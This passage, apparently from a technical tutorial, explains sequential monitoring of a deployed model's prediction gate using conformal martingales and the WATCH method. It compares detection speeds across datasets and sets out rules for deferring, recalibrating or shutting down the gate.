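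If the p-values are evenly spread, the average multiplier is 1 and the bet is fair. The chance that the money ever reaches c is then at most 1/c, by Ville's inequality, which the last section also used. An alarm set to go off at 100 therefore has at most a 1 percent chance of ever going off when the p-values are evenly spread. After the cases in the table, ten more with a p-value of 0.05 would set it off. In practice, the gambler spreads the money over several bets, including one that the p-values will be high.

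A gambler who has bet unsuccessfully for a long time has little money left when a change comes. With the bet in the table, 200 ordinary cases typically reduce 1 unit to about 0.0001. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021), which proposes these martingales for deciding when to retrain a model, notes that the simple alarm works well at first and then becomes less efficient. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, a standard remedy, adds up the factors by which the money has grown since each earlier case and raises an alarm when the total reaches c. A false alarm takes at least c cases on average, but the procedure does not limit the chance of ever having one.

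The larger drawback for a gate is that the martingale reacts to any change in the scores, even one that raises coverage. If the retailer stops shipping abroad, its forecasts become more accurate and coverage rises, but the p-values are no longer evenly spread. Prinster and colleagues found that the ordinary martingale raised an alarm on medical spending data although coverage had gone up.

### What WATCH adds

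WATCH is designed to adapt to mild changes in the inputs and raise an alarm for other changes. It runs two martingales, one of which uses only the inputs. When that one detects a change, WATCH starts to reweight the calibration cases, as in weighted conformal prediction. The main martingale is then computed from the reweighted p-values.

Comparing the two martingales also helps to find the cause. If only the input martingale reacts, the inputs have changed but the reweighting is correcting for the change. If both react, the inputs have probably moved too far from the calibration data. If only the main martingale reacts, the relation between inputs and right answers has probably changed, for example because of a new returns policy.

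Prinster and colleagues measured how many cases each method needed to detect a change in that relation, averaged over 200 runs. Each of the three methods in the table had at most a 1 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm.

| Data | WATCH | Ordinary martingale | Podkopaev and Ramdas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 475 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 192 | 608 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 813 |

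WATCH was three to five times as fast as the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas, but so was the ordinary martingale, which means the speed comes from betting on p-values, not from the reweighting. The advantage shrank when the methods only had to control the average time to a false alarm. On the bicycle data, WATCH then took 156 cases to raise an alarm, and the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas took 154.

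The two approaches also test for different things. An alarm from Podkopaev and Ramdas's procedure means that errors have risen by more than the retailer tolerates, while an alarm from WATCH means that the data no longer fit the calibration cases after reweighting. That mismatch may or may not have made the actions worse. WATCH's false-alarm guarantee assumes that the estimated weights are exactly right.

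Early versions of the *WATCH* paper claimed that reweighted p-values are always independent. Prinster and colleagues later found a counterexample with three observations and added the condition that each new case may depend on which cases came before it but not on their order. They say the correction doesn't affect their experiments.

Reweighting also creates a problem for an audited gate, because it changes the prediction sets and therefore the rule that the audit measured. The retailer could use WATCH only as a monitor and leave the gate's threshold unchanged until the next recalibration.

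All these monitors need the correct answers, or labels, for at least some new cases. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) supplements labels with a second model's predictions, and *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) uses only the inputs. Both methods could give an early warning while the retailer waits for labels. But a method that uses only the inputs would miss a change like the customs strike, which affected only the delivery times.

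### When to defer, recalibrate or shut down

The retailer should decide on its responses before launch, for the same reason that it fixes α in advance. The table gives a reasonable set of rules.

| What the retailer finds | Response |
|---|---|
| A request unlike anything in the audit, such as one in a new language or with a missing field | Defer that request |
| A group whose error bound is above the limit, or with too few audited actions for a useful bound | Defer the whole group |
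| A change in the inputs while the sampled error rate stays within its limit | Keep the gate running and label a larger sample |
| A drop in coverage that hasn't yet pushed wrong actions over their limit | Recalibrate on recent cases, then audit again |
| An alarm for wrong actions | Shut the gate down |
| A new model, prompt or source of data | Shut the gate down until it passes a new audit |
| No more labels for the sampled actions | Shut the gate down until they resume |

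After an alarm for wrong actions, the retailer should shut the gate down before looking for the cause, so that the assistant doesn't keep making the same mistakes during the search. Recalibration may be enough if the model still ranks good answers above bad ones. If it doesn't, as with the fraud model that gave every request the same probabilities, the retailer needs a better model.

When the gate is shut down, every request goes to a reviewer. The assistant can still compute its prediction sets without acting on them. The retailer then gets the right answer for every request, including those the assistant would have acted on, and can divide these cases at random between the next calibration set and the next audit set.
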